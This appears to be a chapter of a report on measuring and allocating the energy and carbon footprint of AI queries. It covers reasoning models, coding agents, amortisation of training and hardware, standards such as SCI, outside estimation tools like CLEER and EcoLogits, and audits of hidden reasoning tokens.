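| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 Wh | 0.55 Wh | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1 (a slimmed-down version) | 0.050 Wh | 7.6 Wh | 153 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 Wh | 12.8 Wh | 697 |

OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5.3 Wh per prompt on its low reasoning setting and 8.5 Wh on its high one. SmolLM3, with about a fortieth of the parameters, used more than either. A user who picked the smallest model to save energy could easily end up using more.

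Energy use varies mainly with the length of the output, including the intermediate steps. Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025) reports a test in which Luccioni fixed the length of the answers. The smaller gpt-oss model's energy use roughly doubled each time the length did, from 0.49 Wh at 25 tokens to 0.98 Wh at 50 and 2.02 Wh at 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 only about doubled its use over the whole range, from 4.0 to 7.9 Wh. The absolute values are far above those of a commercial service, so only the growth is useful here.

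The ratios may be so high largely because the answers with reasoning off were very short. A settings file that Hugging Face hosts for the project's February 2025 text test fixes every answer at ten tokens, which is less than a full sentence. Models of similar size used about as much energy with reasoning off in December as they did in February, so the limit was probably still in place. If so, the 300- to 800-fold increase in tokens that Ebert and colleagues report would mean answers of 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, a believable length for a worked solution. Those answers would be only 10 to 27 times as long as an ordinary chatbot answer of 300 tokens.

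ML.ENERGY measured a 23-fold difference in energy use for Qwen 3 32B between science questions with reasoning and ordinary conversation, which fits this explanation. Switching reasoning on for a hard question probably uses tens of times more energy, not hundreds. That difference is still too large for one figure to cover both modes, and AI Energy Score lists reasoning results separately. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) likewise announced problem solving with reasoning as a separate task.

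### What counts as a query for an agent

Agents widen the range much further. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, examined his own use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts. These led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate is that this used 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt.

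Hausfather could count the tokens because Claude Code keeps a log on the user's computer. His first total was twice the true one because the relevant files existed in two copies and Claude, which did the sums, counted both. He used other people's estimates to convert tokens into energy, since Anthropic publishes no figures. Three methods gave totals between 70 and 330 kWh.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the way agents work. At each step, the model reads everything the agent has gathered so far, including instructions, files and earlier results. The server stores most of this in processed form, so rereading it takes less energy than the first reading. Rereading accounted for 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and text written by the model for 0.4%. He assumed that rereading takes 10% of the energy of a first reading, in line with the prices companies charge, and tried 1% and 25% as lower and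 upper limits.

Hausfather estimates that his average prompt uses about 600 times the energy of a median chatbot prompt, but this compares his mean with Google's median. Compared with Garland and Heneghan's mean of 0.8 Wh, the ratio is about 190. Fast Company Middle East wrongly reported that his "median prompt" used around 150 kilowatt-hours, when the figure was a mean in watt-hours.

Hausfather describes himself as a heavier user than most people. At his rate, one person uses about 1.1 MWh a year, a tenth of an average American household's electricity. Sixteen people like him would use about as much as the 17 MWh estimated for the 20,000-student university in the 2026 scenario. His model calls processed an average of about 230,000 tokens, whereas Garland and Heneghan capped requests at 128,000. If even a few dozen of the university's researchers already work this way, the estimate is too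 low.

Skeptical Science also gives estimates by Simon Couch, Andy Masley, Hannah Ritchie and Watershed, which has proposed a standard for accounting for companies' AI emissions.

| Estimate | What it covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | Median Claude Code session: 24 calls, 592,000 tokens | 41 Wh |
| Hausfather | Median Claude Code session: over 100 calls, about 10 million tokens | 600 Wh |
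| Masley | Session of 100,000 tokens with Claude Opus | 459 Wh |
| Watershed | Workflow of 5 to 50 calls to a leading model | 50–500 Wh |
| Ritchie | One of 24 agent requests in a heavy user's day | 100 Wh |

Hausfather attributes the differences to how people use the tools. That can explain the gap between Hausfather's figure and Couch's, because Hausfather's sessions involve about 17 times as many tokens and use about 15 times as much energy. But Masley's figure implies about 70 times as much energy per token as either of the others, which usage can't explain. Masley may be counting tokens differently, by leaving out the times the model rereads them.

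The word "query" is also ambiguous. If a query is one instruction from a person, a request for a synonym and an instruction that keeps twenty agents running overnight each count as one. If it is one model call, Hausfather's average falls from 150 Wh to about 12 Wh, although the total electricity used is the same. A provider could therefore report a lower figure by counting calls. Some requests, such as automatic code suggestions and scheduled jobs, don't come directly from a person, so nobody would see a figure printed under the answer.

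### Tokens, answers, sessions, tasks and months

Energy can be reported for several units, and each suits a different purpose:

| Unit | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Comparing two ways of running one model | How many tokens the work needed, and of which kind |
| Answer | Showing a chatbot user the cost of one request | Follow-up questions, and often the calls behind the answer |
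| Session | Following a stretch of work with an agent | How long the session was and how much got done |
| Finished task | Comparing models of different ability | Work that nobody can clearly call finished |
| Month | Bills, budgets and annual reports | Which tasks used the energy |

Energy per token is the easiest measure to calculate and probably the most misleading for agents. Hausfather's 170 kWh over 3.2 billion tokens comes to about 53 Wh per million tokens. A chatbot exchange of about 1,000 tokens that uses 0.24 Wh comes to 240 Wh per million. By this measure, the agent looks more than four times as efficient as the chatbot, because nearly all its tokens are repeat readings, which use little energy.

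Energy per finished task is the figure closest to what people want from an AI system. Suppose a small model uses 2 Wh per attempt at a programming problem and succeeds one time in five, while a larger model uses 6 Wh and succeeds three times in four. The small model uses an average of 10 Wh per solved problem and the larger one uses 8, even though a figure on each answer would favour the small one. Garland and Heneghan similarly point out that a less capable model can look efficient in ratings because it does less useful work. However, it can be hard to decide when a task is finished. A test can settle this for code, but not for career advice.

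For everyday use, it seems best to report one figure for each instruction, including every model call it triggered, alongside a monthly total. During a long job, the agent could show a running total so that the user can stop the job.

### The figures that belong beside the headline

If each answer comes with its own measured figure, software can add the figures up and nobody needs an average. So far, though, companies have published one number for all their answers. That number should be a mean rather than a median, so that customers can multiply it by their number of answers to estimate a total. The provider should also state the period it covers.

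The provider should also publish how much energy use varies between queries. For the ten queries at the start of this section, it could report that the median was 0.3 Wh, the mean was 1 Wh and the top tenth used 60% of the energy. A reader could then see that an ordinary question uses little energy and that most of the possible savings would come from a few requests.

The figures also need a breakdown by type of task, because even a correct mean gives a poor estimate for a customer whose work differs from the average. At the mean for each kind of request in the university model, 90 general chats and 10 deep problems would use about 78 Wh, while 50 of each would use about 286 Wh. A law faculty and a physics department could send the same number of requests and differ by that much in energy use.

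The last item is the average number of model calls behind each instruction, together with the definition of a query. In the 2030 scenario, a university that multiplied its own count of messages by the correct mean of 0.8 Wh would get 52 MWh, less than a fifth of the full estimate. If it also knew how many calls those messages triggered, it would get about 112 MWh, or 39% of the full estimate. Finding the rest would require knowing how much energy the agents' calls use, so providers should list agent work as a separate type of task.

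## Charging training and hardware to each answer

The energy figures so far cover only the running of a finished model. Before the model answers anyone, the provider has already used a great deal of energy to train it. Amortisation spreads a one-off cost like this over everything it helps to produce:

Training energy per answer = total training energy ÷ number of answers over the model's life

Assume that training takes 50 GWh (50 billion watt-hours) and that the model then answers 2.5 billion queries a day, the rate reported for ChatGPT in 2025. Under these assumptions, the charge depends heavily on how long the model lasts and how many people use it:

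| Queries a day | Life of the model | Training energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 1 year | 0.055 Wh |
| 2.5 billion | 3 months | 0.22 Wh |
| 100 million | 1 year | 1.4 Wh |
| 10 million | 1 year | 14 Wh |

If a better model replaces this one after three months, each answer's share of the training energy is almost as much as the 0.24 Wh Google's median prompt uses to run.

### Why nobody knows the divisor

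The provider has to choose a divisor before the model's first answer, without knowing how long the model will be in use or how popular it will be. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, Amazon, 2026) lists lifetimes from about 13 months for Claude 2 to 25 months for GPT-4. Lifespan is hard to predict because companies retire a model when a better one appears, and the better one may come from a competitor. Use is just as hard to predict. ChatGPT's traffic rose 55% after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a lasting rise of that size would cut the charge per answer by about 35%.

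Two estimates start from the same 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training but reach different figures per query because they divide it by different amounts of use. Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, estimates that GPT-4 handled 1.4 trillion queries in its 25 months, which gives 0.007 grams per query. (Kron's printed figure is a thousand times smaller because of a mix-up between kilograms and grams.) *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), an accounting framework for companies that buy AI services, assumes a lifetime of 100 trillion tokens. That gives 0.1 grams for a query of 1,000 tokens, 14 times as much. At 2.5 billion such queries a day, ChatGPT would process 100 trillion tokens in 40 days, so the framework's default probably overstates training emissions per query for the most popular models.

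Bashir and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious forecast, revising it every quarter or year, and making a final correction when the model retires. This could work well in an annual report but is awkward for a figure shown under an answer. A provider that expected the model in the example to last a year would charge 0.055 Wh per answer. If the model retired after three months, its answers would have accounted for only 12.5 of the 50 GWh. The final correction would raise the charge to 0.22 Wh per answer, but the users who saw the lower figure would probably never hear about it.

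### Failed runs and research

The 50 GWh in the example covers only the final training run. Developers also run small experiments, abandon runs that go wrong and train models that they never release. Ebert and colleagues report that the final training run took 5.7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, while research and development took 64.5%. The second figure doesn't include the first. Both come from an estimate by Epoch AI, which AIgazine gives in dollars:

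| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $0.40 billion | 5.7% |
| Final runs of other released models | $0.08 billion | 1.1% |
| All other research and development | $4.5 billion | 64.5% |
| Inference | $2.0 billion | 28.7% |

The 5.7% therefore covers GPT-4.5 alone. All the final runs together took about 7%, and research and development including those runs took 71%, roughly ten times as much. If energy use were proportional to spending, including all research and development would raise the charge in the example from 0.055 to about 0.57 Wh for a model that lasts a year, and from 0.22 to about 2.3 Wh for one that lasts three months.

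Budget shares only approximate energy shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. A dollar spent on research therefore probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, and idle chips also draw less power than busy ones. The multiplier also varies between companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development spending on computing at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai, so the full cost was about four times that of the final runs at MiniMax and eight times at Z.ai.

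The best measured breakdown is an older one, for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from 2022. An international research project trained it on a French supercomputer, and the later carbon study, as Bashir and colleagues summarise it, gives these running totals:

| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Power that the chips used for the final run | 24.7 |
| Plus idle machines and shared equipment | 39.3 |
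| Plus making the hardware | 50.5 |
| Plus experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 |

The total grows fivefold without any change in the model. Even people with access to the machines found some of this hard to determine. The model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), put the first three items at 81 tonnes, a higher figure than the later study's, mainly because it attributed 45 tonnes to idle equipment and the later study attributed less than 15.

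BLOOM's emissions were low partly because French electricity is clean, emitting 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI trained the earlier GPT-3 on a grid that emitted 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the run emitted about 500 tonnes. That is 20 times BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes, but the difference between the grids alone accounts for a factor of 7.5. Readers therefore need energy figures as well as emissions to compare how efficiently two developers train their models.

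Running BLOOM on 16 chips emitted about 20 kilograms of CO2 equivalent a day. At that rate, it would take more than three years to match the emissions of the final training run and about 17 years to match those of the whole project. Training makes up most of the footprint of a research model with few users, but a much smaller part of a popular chatbot's. For a model that took 45 GWh to train and receives 10 million requests a day, Bashir and colleagues calculate that training accounts for 94% of the emissions per answer counting only the final run, and 99% including research. At 2.5 billion requests a day, the shares fall to 6% and 25%.

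### Rules for dividing the total

A provider that has settled on a total still needs a rule for sharing it out:

| Rule | What each answer carries | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per query | The same amount for every request | A one-word reply pays as much as a long job |
| Share per token | An amount that grows with length | Some tokens take far more work than others |
| Share by revenue | An amount that grows with the price paid | Changing the price changes the footprint |
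| Fixed writing-off period | Part of each day's instalment | The charge stops on an arbitrary date |
| No charge | Nothing | Training disappears from the figure |

In the first example, an equal share assigns 0.055 Wh to every query. If the average query uses 1,000 tokens, a share per token assigns 0.22 Wh to a 4,000-token conversation and almost nothing to a ten-token reply. Bashir and colleagues prefer tokens for language models and suggest reporting chip time as a second measure.

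The token rule can overstate the training energy for agents, because they reread so much text. Zeke Hausfather's average prompt to Claude Code processed about 2.8 million tokens, nearly all of them repeat readings. At 0.055 Wh per 1,000 tokens, the rule would add about 155 Wh of training energy to that prompt, doubling its footprint. Counting a repeat reading as a tenth of a token, in line with its price, would avoid most of that increase.

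Allocating the environmental impact of training and hardware by revenue would assign none of it to people who use a free service, and a price cut would make a company's answers look greener. Bashir and colleagues consider this rule useful inside a company but unsuitable for published figures.

A provider that spreads training energy over a fixed period doesn't have to forecast total use. Over a year, 50 GWh comes to 137 MWh a day, which the provider divides by that day's queries. Each answer's share doubles on a day with half the usual traffic and drops to zero on day 366, although the model hasn't changed.

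Another option is to charge each year's research and training to the same year's answers, which requires no forecast. OpenAI spent about 2.5 times as much on research and development computing in 2024 as on inference. If energy use were proportional to spending, an answer that used 0.34 Wh to run would be charged about another 0.85 Wh. The true ratio is probably lower, because the inference figure leaves out the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

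Google leaves training out of its per-prompt figure. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, calls this a major exclusion for anyone who wants the full life-cycle impact. But leaving it out lets Google measure the figure without predicting future use.

### Distilled, open and shared models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends assigning to the student the energy the teacher used to generate those answers, but none of the energy used to train the teacher. Similarly, manufacturers count the energy used to reprocess recycled aluminium, but not the energy used in the original smelting.

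This avoids double counting and rewards developers for making smaller models, but the charge can be tiny. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. At 0.34 Wh each, those exchanges would have used about 4.4 MWh, which is negligible beside a large training run. The rule also fails if a company trains a huge teacher model and never releases it. The teacher would have no public answers to which its training could be charged, so the charge would have to pass to the student models.

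Open models raise a different problem because anyone can download the weights and run them privately, so nobody can count the answers or calculate each one's share of the training emissions. Llama's training emissions would be counted thousands of times if every company that runs Meta's model reported them in full, and not at all if none did. Bashir and colleagues list three options: only the developer reports training emissions, the developer publishes an amount to count for each download or call, or each user of the model declares a fraction and explains it.

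The first option seems the most workable, and Meta already publishes the necessary numbers. For Llama 3.3, it reported 7 million hours of chip time and 11,390 tonnes of emissions by location-based accounting. It reported zero emissions by market-based accounting, which credits its contracts for clean power. Spreading the market-based figure across answers would therefore add no training emissions to any of them.

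A single base model may also power a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine. If one company runs all three, it can add up their tokens and assign each token an equal share of the resources used to train the model. If other companies have trained the base model further for their own products, they need a figure for its original training from the developer, much as a carmaker needs a figure for its steel from the supplier.

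Developers also keep updating models after release, so training has no clear end. The developer can treat an update as a new model with its own account, or add the update's energy to the old model's uncharged energy. In the first example, half the 50 GWh is still uncharged after six months. A 5 GWh update at that point would raise the charge per answer for the remaining six months from 0.055 to 0.066 Wh.

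### What one more answer causes

By the time a user picks a model from a menu, the provider has already trained it. Another query causes no more training, so its marginal energy (the extra energy it causes) is only the energy used to answer it. Average accounting adds a share of the energy the provider used beforehand.

Adding average training energy to each answer's label can lead a user to choose the model that uses more energy to answer. Suppose an old, popular model uses 0.30 Wh to run a query, and its training energy averages 0.02 Wh per query. A new model uses only 0.20 Wh to run a query, but its training energy averages 0.22 Wh because few people have used it yet. The label would show 0.32 Wh for the old model and 0.42 Wh for the new one, even though switching to the new one saves 0.10 Wh per query. The average also falls whenever people ask more questions, so the label would show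 a lower figure even as total energy use rose.

On the other hand, if the figure for each answer leaves out training, nobody who uses AI appears responsible for it, although companies train models because they expect people to use them. One person's questions won't change a company's plans, but those of a hundred million subscribers probably will. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes a similar choice for electricity, between the average emissions rate of the existing grid and a long-run marginal rate, which counts emissions from the power stations that companies build because demand keeps growing. A long-run figure for an AI answer would include the part of the next model's training that today's use helps to bring about.

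Each answer's share of training would be hard to estimate. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its revenue was only around $3.7 billion. Investors were paying for much of the training in the hope of future customers, so one year's answers were only loosely connected to the next model.

Marginal accounting suits someone deciding whether to send a query or which model to use. Average accounting is better for an annual report, or for a government that wants to know the total resources AI uses and who should be responsible for that use. A figure shown under an answer mainly serves the first purpose, so it should exclude training, and the training total should appear on the model's own page.

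### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral AI kept the two apart in this way in July 2025, in a study presented in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). The company carried out the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The study counted greenhouse gases, water and the depletion of minerals. It covered making and running the servers but left out users' own devices.

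| | Mistral Large 2 | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Minerals (antimony equivalent) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

Antimony equivalent is a unit that weights each mineral by its scarcity. Mistral's figures for one answer, which it calls "marginal", include a share of the impact of making the servers but not of training the model.

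The middle column is ambiguous. Mistral labels it the footprint of training but also describes it as the impact "after 18 months of usage", as of January 2025. *Expert Assessment* (2025) interprets it as training plus 18 months of use. That is hard to reconcile with the release date of Large 2, July 2024, which was only six months before January 2025.

If the whole 20,400 tonnes came from training, training emitted as much as about 18 billion answers. The equivalent figures are about 6 billion answers for water and 4 billion for minerals, so the total impact of a model's answers can exceed that of its training on one measure and fall far short on another. If the totals include some impact from using the model, all three numbers are too high.

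Mistral proposes requiring companies to publish the impact of training and the marginal impact of an answer. A third figure, inference's share of the model's life-cycle impact, would be optional. An outsider would need that share, or the number of answers, to spread the training impact across answers. The share is also commercially sensitive. If Mistral revealed that inference made up half of its model's lifetime emissions, anyone could calculate from the other two figures that the model had given roughly 18 billion answers.

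### Making the chips

Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases released in making hardware and buildings. The usual way to charge them comes from the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification. Its publisher is the Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula:

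Embodied share = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Take the answer from the formula for one request, which needed 0.145 seconds of a server with eight H100 chips. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites Nvidia's figure of 164 kilograms for a chip of this class, so eight come to 1,312 kilograms. It assumes a life of four years, or 126 million seconds. The answer reserved the whole server, so the last term is one:

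1,312,000 g × (0.145 ÷ 126,000,000) × 1 = 0.0015 g

If the server is in use only half the time, the share doubles to 0.003 grams. The electricity for the answer (0.42 Wh) emits about 0.14 grams on a grid at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the chips add roughly 2% to that. Hosts, racks, networking and the building add another 25% to 40% to the hardware figure.

Other estimates of the hardware share are much higher. Kron summarises a life-cycle study of Google's own AI chips, in which manufacturing and construction caused about 11% of total emissions. For BLOOM, hardware caused 22% of the 50.5 tonnes. The Green Software Foundation cites a range of around 10% to over 60% for data centres.

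Part of this spread comes from differences in the carbon attributed to electricity. The same quantity of hardware and other direct emissions makes up 11% of the carbon from Google's median prompt under location-based accounting but 30% under market-based accounting. The rest of the spread comes largely from poor data. Mistral AI had to approximate the emissions from making its GPUs, and Carbone 4 called on Nvidia and other companies in the supply chain to disclose more.

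The case for including chips in a per-answer figure is stronger than the case for including training. While a server works on one answer, part of it is unavailable for others, and a provider whose servers are full has to buy more. Extra queries at busy times therefore cause extra manufacturing, but not extra training of the model that answers them.

### What the standards prescribe

The SCI specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in March 2024. It defines a score:

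SCI = (energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + embodied emissions) ÷ functional unit

The functional unit is whatever the software delivers, such as a token or an image. A company can't improve its score by buying carbon offsets, such as tree planting.

The Green Software Foundation first planned to treat training as another embodied emission. Its *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) promised an exact equation for allocating emissions but noted that training was harder to divide up than hardware and that "a clear apportionment method is needed". The final version instead uses two scores, according to the foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*. The provider score covers development and training, and the consumer score covers use.

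The consumer score gives emissions in grams per token for a language model and in grams per completed workflow for an agent. For the provider score, a developer chooses between emissions per computing operation, per token of training data and per parameter. Training emissions are therefore not assigned to individual answers, so nobody has to forecast how many answers there will be. But the provider score doesn't show total training emissions. A developer that did twice as much training with the same efficiency would have twice the emissions and the same score per operation. The scores don't need independent verification. The Green Software Foundation planned to submit the specification to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

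Older standards have no specific rule for dividing a model's training among its answers. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, which most large companies follow, counts emissions in the year they occur instead of spreading them over several years. ISO 14044, the general standard for life-cycle assessment, requires a study to include every significant process. People who apply it typically leave out only processes below about 1% of energy or mass, so failed runs and research clearly belong in the total. Bashir and colleagues want the industry to agree on product category rules, which for other goods set what every environmental declaration must count.

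Ebert and colleagues list two further documents from 2025. ISO/IEC TR 20226 covers the environmental sustainability of AI systems, and a report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, covers how to assess AI's environmental impact. The ISO document is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

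## Estimating and checking the figures from outside

Anyone with the right hardware can measure an open model, but the most popular models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers. The University of Michigan (2026) points out that its free measuring software can't measure queries to proprietary models in private data centres. An outsider has to estimate instead, usually in three steps:

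1. Infer the model's size and hardware from clues such as its speed and price.
2. Find the energy per token of an open model that resembles it.
3. Multiply by the number of tokens.

The second step can introduce large errors. According to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), published estimates for open models range from about 0.000003 to 0.069 Wh per token, depending on the model's size, the hardware and how busy the hardware is. For a 500-token answer, that is a range of about 0.0015 to 35 Wh.

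A model's price is a weak clue to its size. Scope3, a carbon-accounting company, estimates a model's number of parameters from its price, using a line fitted to the logarithms of both. If size doubles when price doubles on that line, halving the price of an unchanged model will halve its estimated size. The Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons.

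### CLEER

The Sustainable AI Group released its own method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), in September 2026. It has four steps:

- **Testing:** The group measured more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs. It varied the hardware, the batch size and the way the model was spread across chips.
- **Mapping:** It matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is closest. Performance here presumably means mainly speed.
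- **Projection:** It uses the power curves measured for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
- **Distribution:** The result is a range of values instead of a single figure.

Suppose a closed model writes 80 tokens a second for each user, and two open models can match that speed. The first runs on a server that draws 5,000 watts and produces 4,000 tokens a second across all users, or 1.25 joules per token. The second runs on a server that draws 6,000 watts and produces 1,500 tokens a second, or 4 joules per token. A 500-token answer from the closed model would then use between 0.17 and 0.56 Wh.

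Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies the estimates to chat and coding-agent sessions drawn from public data. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session. The dashboard uses the same number of tokens for every model, so its figures don't reflect differences in how much each model tends to write.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate CLEER's true error, because that would require the measurements that CLEER is meant to replace. The group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so any mistakes in those figures also affect the estimates. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, and no accessible tool measures their energy use directly, so the group starts from Google's published figure for the chips. CLEER therefore can't independently check that figure. Comparisons among the other closed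 models are probably more reliable than the absolute values, since a calibration error would tend to push them all in the same direction.

### EcoLogits

EcoLogits is free software that adds an estimate to each request a program sends to an AI service. Rincé and Banse (2025), in *EcoLogits*, describe a method that counts the electricity and the making of the hardware, but leaves out training, networks and users' devices. For closed models, they write, "we have to make educated guesses" about the size and the hardware. The energy calculation is roughly:

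Energy = PUE × (output tokens × energy per output token + the server's other energy during the response)

The energy per output token depends on the batch size and on how many parameters the model uses for each token. The formula omits input tokens, which matters little for a short question but more for an agent, which may reread a hundred thousand tokens at every step.

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, tested the consequences on ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The work came to nearly a billion tokens, of which 95% were repeat readings of stored text. They ran the same records through EcoLogits and through their own model, which also charges for the memory that the chip has to read when it uses stored text:

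| Method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 10 kWh | 7–14 kWh |
| Their model, with stored text free | 37 kWh | 19–73 kWh |
| Their model, with stored text charged for memory reads | 248 kWh | 105–585 kWh |
| Their model, with stored text charged as new | 456 kWh | 232–895 kWh |

The ranges for EcoLogits and the third row are far apart. They reflect only uncertainty about the size of the models, so they don't show how wrong the formula might be.

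No one has checked either method against a meter for requests this long. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted their memory term to requests of about 1,000 tokens, then applied it to contexts a hundred times longer, and they say their figures are at or near the high end of the plausible range. Zeke Hausfather's estimate for his own use of Claude Code works out at about 53 Wh per million tokens, compared with about 10 for EcoLogits and 250 for the new model. The true figure may well be between these last two, but a 25-fold range is too wide for a useful label.

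Agreement between tools can also be misleading when they share a method. Haverford College's *Methodology* describes a browser extension that uses the EcoLogits method to estimate the energy used by ChatGPT and Gemini requests. If the extension and EcoLogits give similar figures, they count as a single estimate.

### Response time as a clue

A user can't see the hardware but can time the answer. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested whether the time is enough to estimate the energy. They chose two small models from Mistral that people can either download or use through the company's paid and free services. They ran 100 prompts ten times on six types of Nvidia chip, measuring time and energy, and sent the same prompts to Mistral. Dividing the average times by the number of tokens gives:

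| Where the model ran | Mistral-7B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chips (older) | 8.1–8.8 ms per token | 11.0–12.2 ms per token |
| H100 and H200 chips (newer) | 4.8–5.6 ms per token | 6.1–7.1 ms per token |
| Mistral's own service | 6.5–6.6 ms per token | 6.6–7.3 ms per token |

Krupp and colleagues concluded that Mistral probably uses the newer chips. NeMo matches well, but Mistral-7B falls between the two groups. They then assumed that Mistral's service uses as much energy per token as their own H100, and estimated about 0.9 milliwatt-hours per token for Mistral-7B.

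The reported error is for a shortcut that multiplies the time by 90% of the chip's rated power, which gave results 16% to 43% below the measured values. Some of the difference may come from the measuring tool. On one version of the H100, the measured energy implies an average draw of about 585 watts from a card rated at 400, so the reading probably includes more than the card.

A bigger problem is that batch size is very hard to infer from response time. At 0.9 milliwatt-hours per token, a 300-token answer from this small model would use 0.27 Wh, more than Google's median for Gemini. Krupp and colleagues ran eight prompts at a time. With 256 requests at once, Luo and colleagues measured only about 0.01 milliwatt-hours per token for another 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. If Mistral also processes many requests at once, the estimate could be tens of times too high. Krupp and colleagues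 acknowledge that they tested only one batch size and only single chips, and they call the result a gross estimate.

### One query in four calculators

The public usually encounters these methods through online footprint calculators. In *The Energy and Environmental Footprint of AI*, Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan (2026) entered the same query into four calculators, and the highest estimate was more than 50 times the lowest. *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency*, in The Regulatory Review, gives the gap as 58-fold for the same AI model, even after the researchers controlled the inputs and standardised the outputs.

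Vandenbergh and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to facts that companies don't disclose, including the model's size and code, the chip and the data centre. Two assumptions would be enough to produce a gap this large. Laboratory results for Llama 3.1 differ by a factor of 43, mostly because of batch size, and counting the whole system instead of only the working chips multiplies the estimate by about 1.7. Together, these differences produce a factor of about 73, not including any uncertainty about the size of a closed model.

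Carbon estimates require further assumptions. The CLEER dashboard defaults to a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's own figures imply a PUE of about 1.09 and, after crediting its clean-power contracts, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. For the same computing, CLEER's defaults give nine times as much carbon as Google's figures. Users can change both defaults, but many probably won't.

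Microsoft's researchers argue in *Energy Use of AI Inference* that public estimates systematically overstate energy use. The evidence on batch size supports this for chatbots, but estimates for agents can understate energy use if they ignore input tokens.

### What a user can check

A figure from the provider removes most of this guesswork, but the user has to trust the provider. A user can catch some absurd claims by comparing the figure with the length of the visible answer, the time it took and the price. If an answer appears at 50 tokens a second after a 40-second pause, the model may have written about 2,000 hidden tokens during the pause, so a reported count of 50,000 would look suspicious. The test is rough because a queue or a web search can also cause a pause.

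Outsiders cannot see the facts that matter most, which are the hidden reasoning tokens, the batch size, the location and the provider's power contracts. Hidden tokens and batch size can each change the energy an answer uses more than tenfold. Carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour are 17 times as high in Poland as in Sweden, according to the figures that Vartziotis and colleagues use.

Logs can be misleading even when nobody has falsified them. Claude Code sometimes hands part of a job to a subagent, a second copy of the assistant with its own working memory. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log recorded only the last model call each subagent made. For 106 such jobs, it showed 6 million tokens, while the subagents' own logs showed 60 million. Correcting the error and adding some background jobs raised the total energy estimate by only about 5%, partly because most of the missing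 calls used a small model. The error could be much larger for someone who delegated more work to large models.

### Auditing hidden tokens

Researchers have studied hidden tokens mainly because customers pay for them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most major providers charge for the full reasoning but show customers only a summary. A provider could therefore overstate the token count and overcharge. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation and describes a similar risk with agents, call inflation, in which the provider overstates the number of model calls. Neither paper shows that any company has done this.

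*Predictive Auditing* proposes a model that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, so that an auditor can question a reported length far from the estimate. The method can catch only large discrepancies, because two models may reason at very different lengths and reach the same answer.

*CoIn* (2025) describes a way for an outside auditor to check a provider's count of hidden tokens without reading the text. The provider converts the tokens into numerical fingerprints and arranges them in a hash tree, which the auditor uses to verify the count. A second test checks whether the hidden text is relevant, in case the provider has padded it. In experiments, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

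That result depends on how the provider cheats. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit is unreliable when the provider supplies the evidence, and that a dependable audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as signed records from secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a rerun by a third party.

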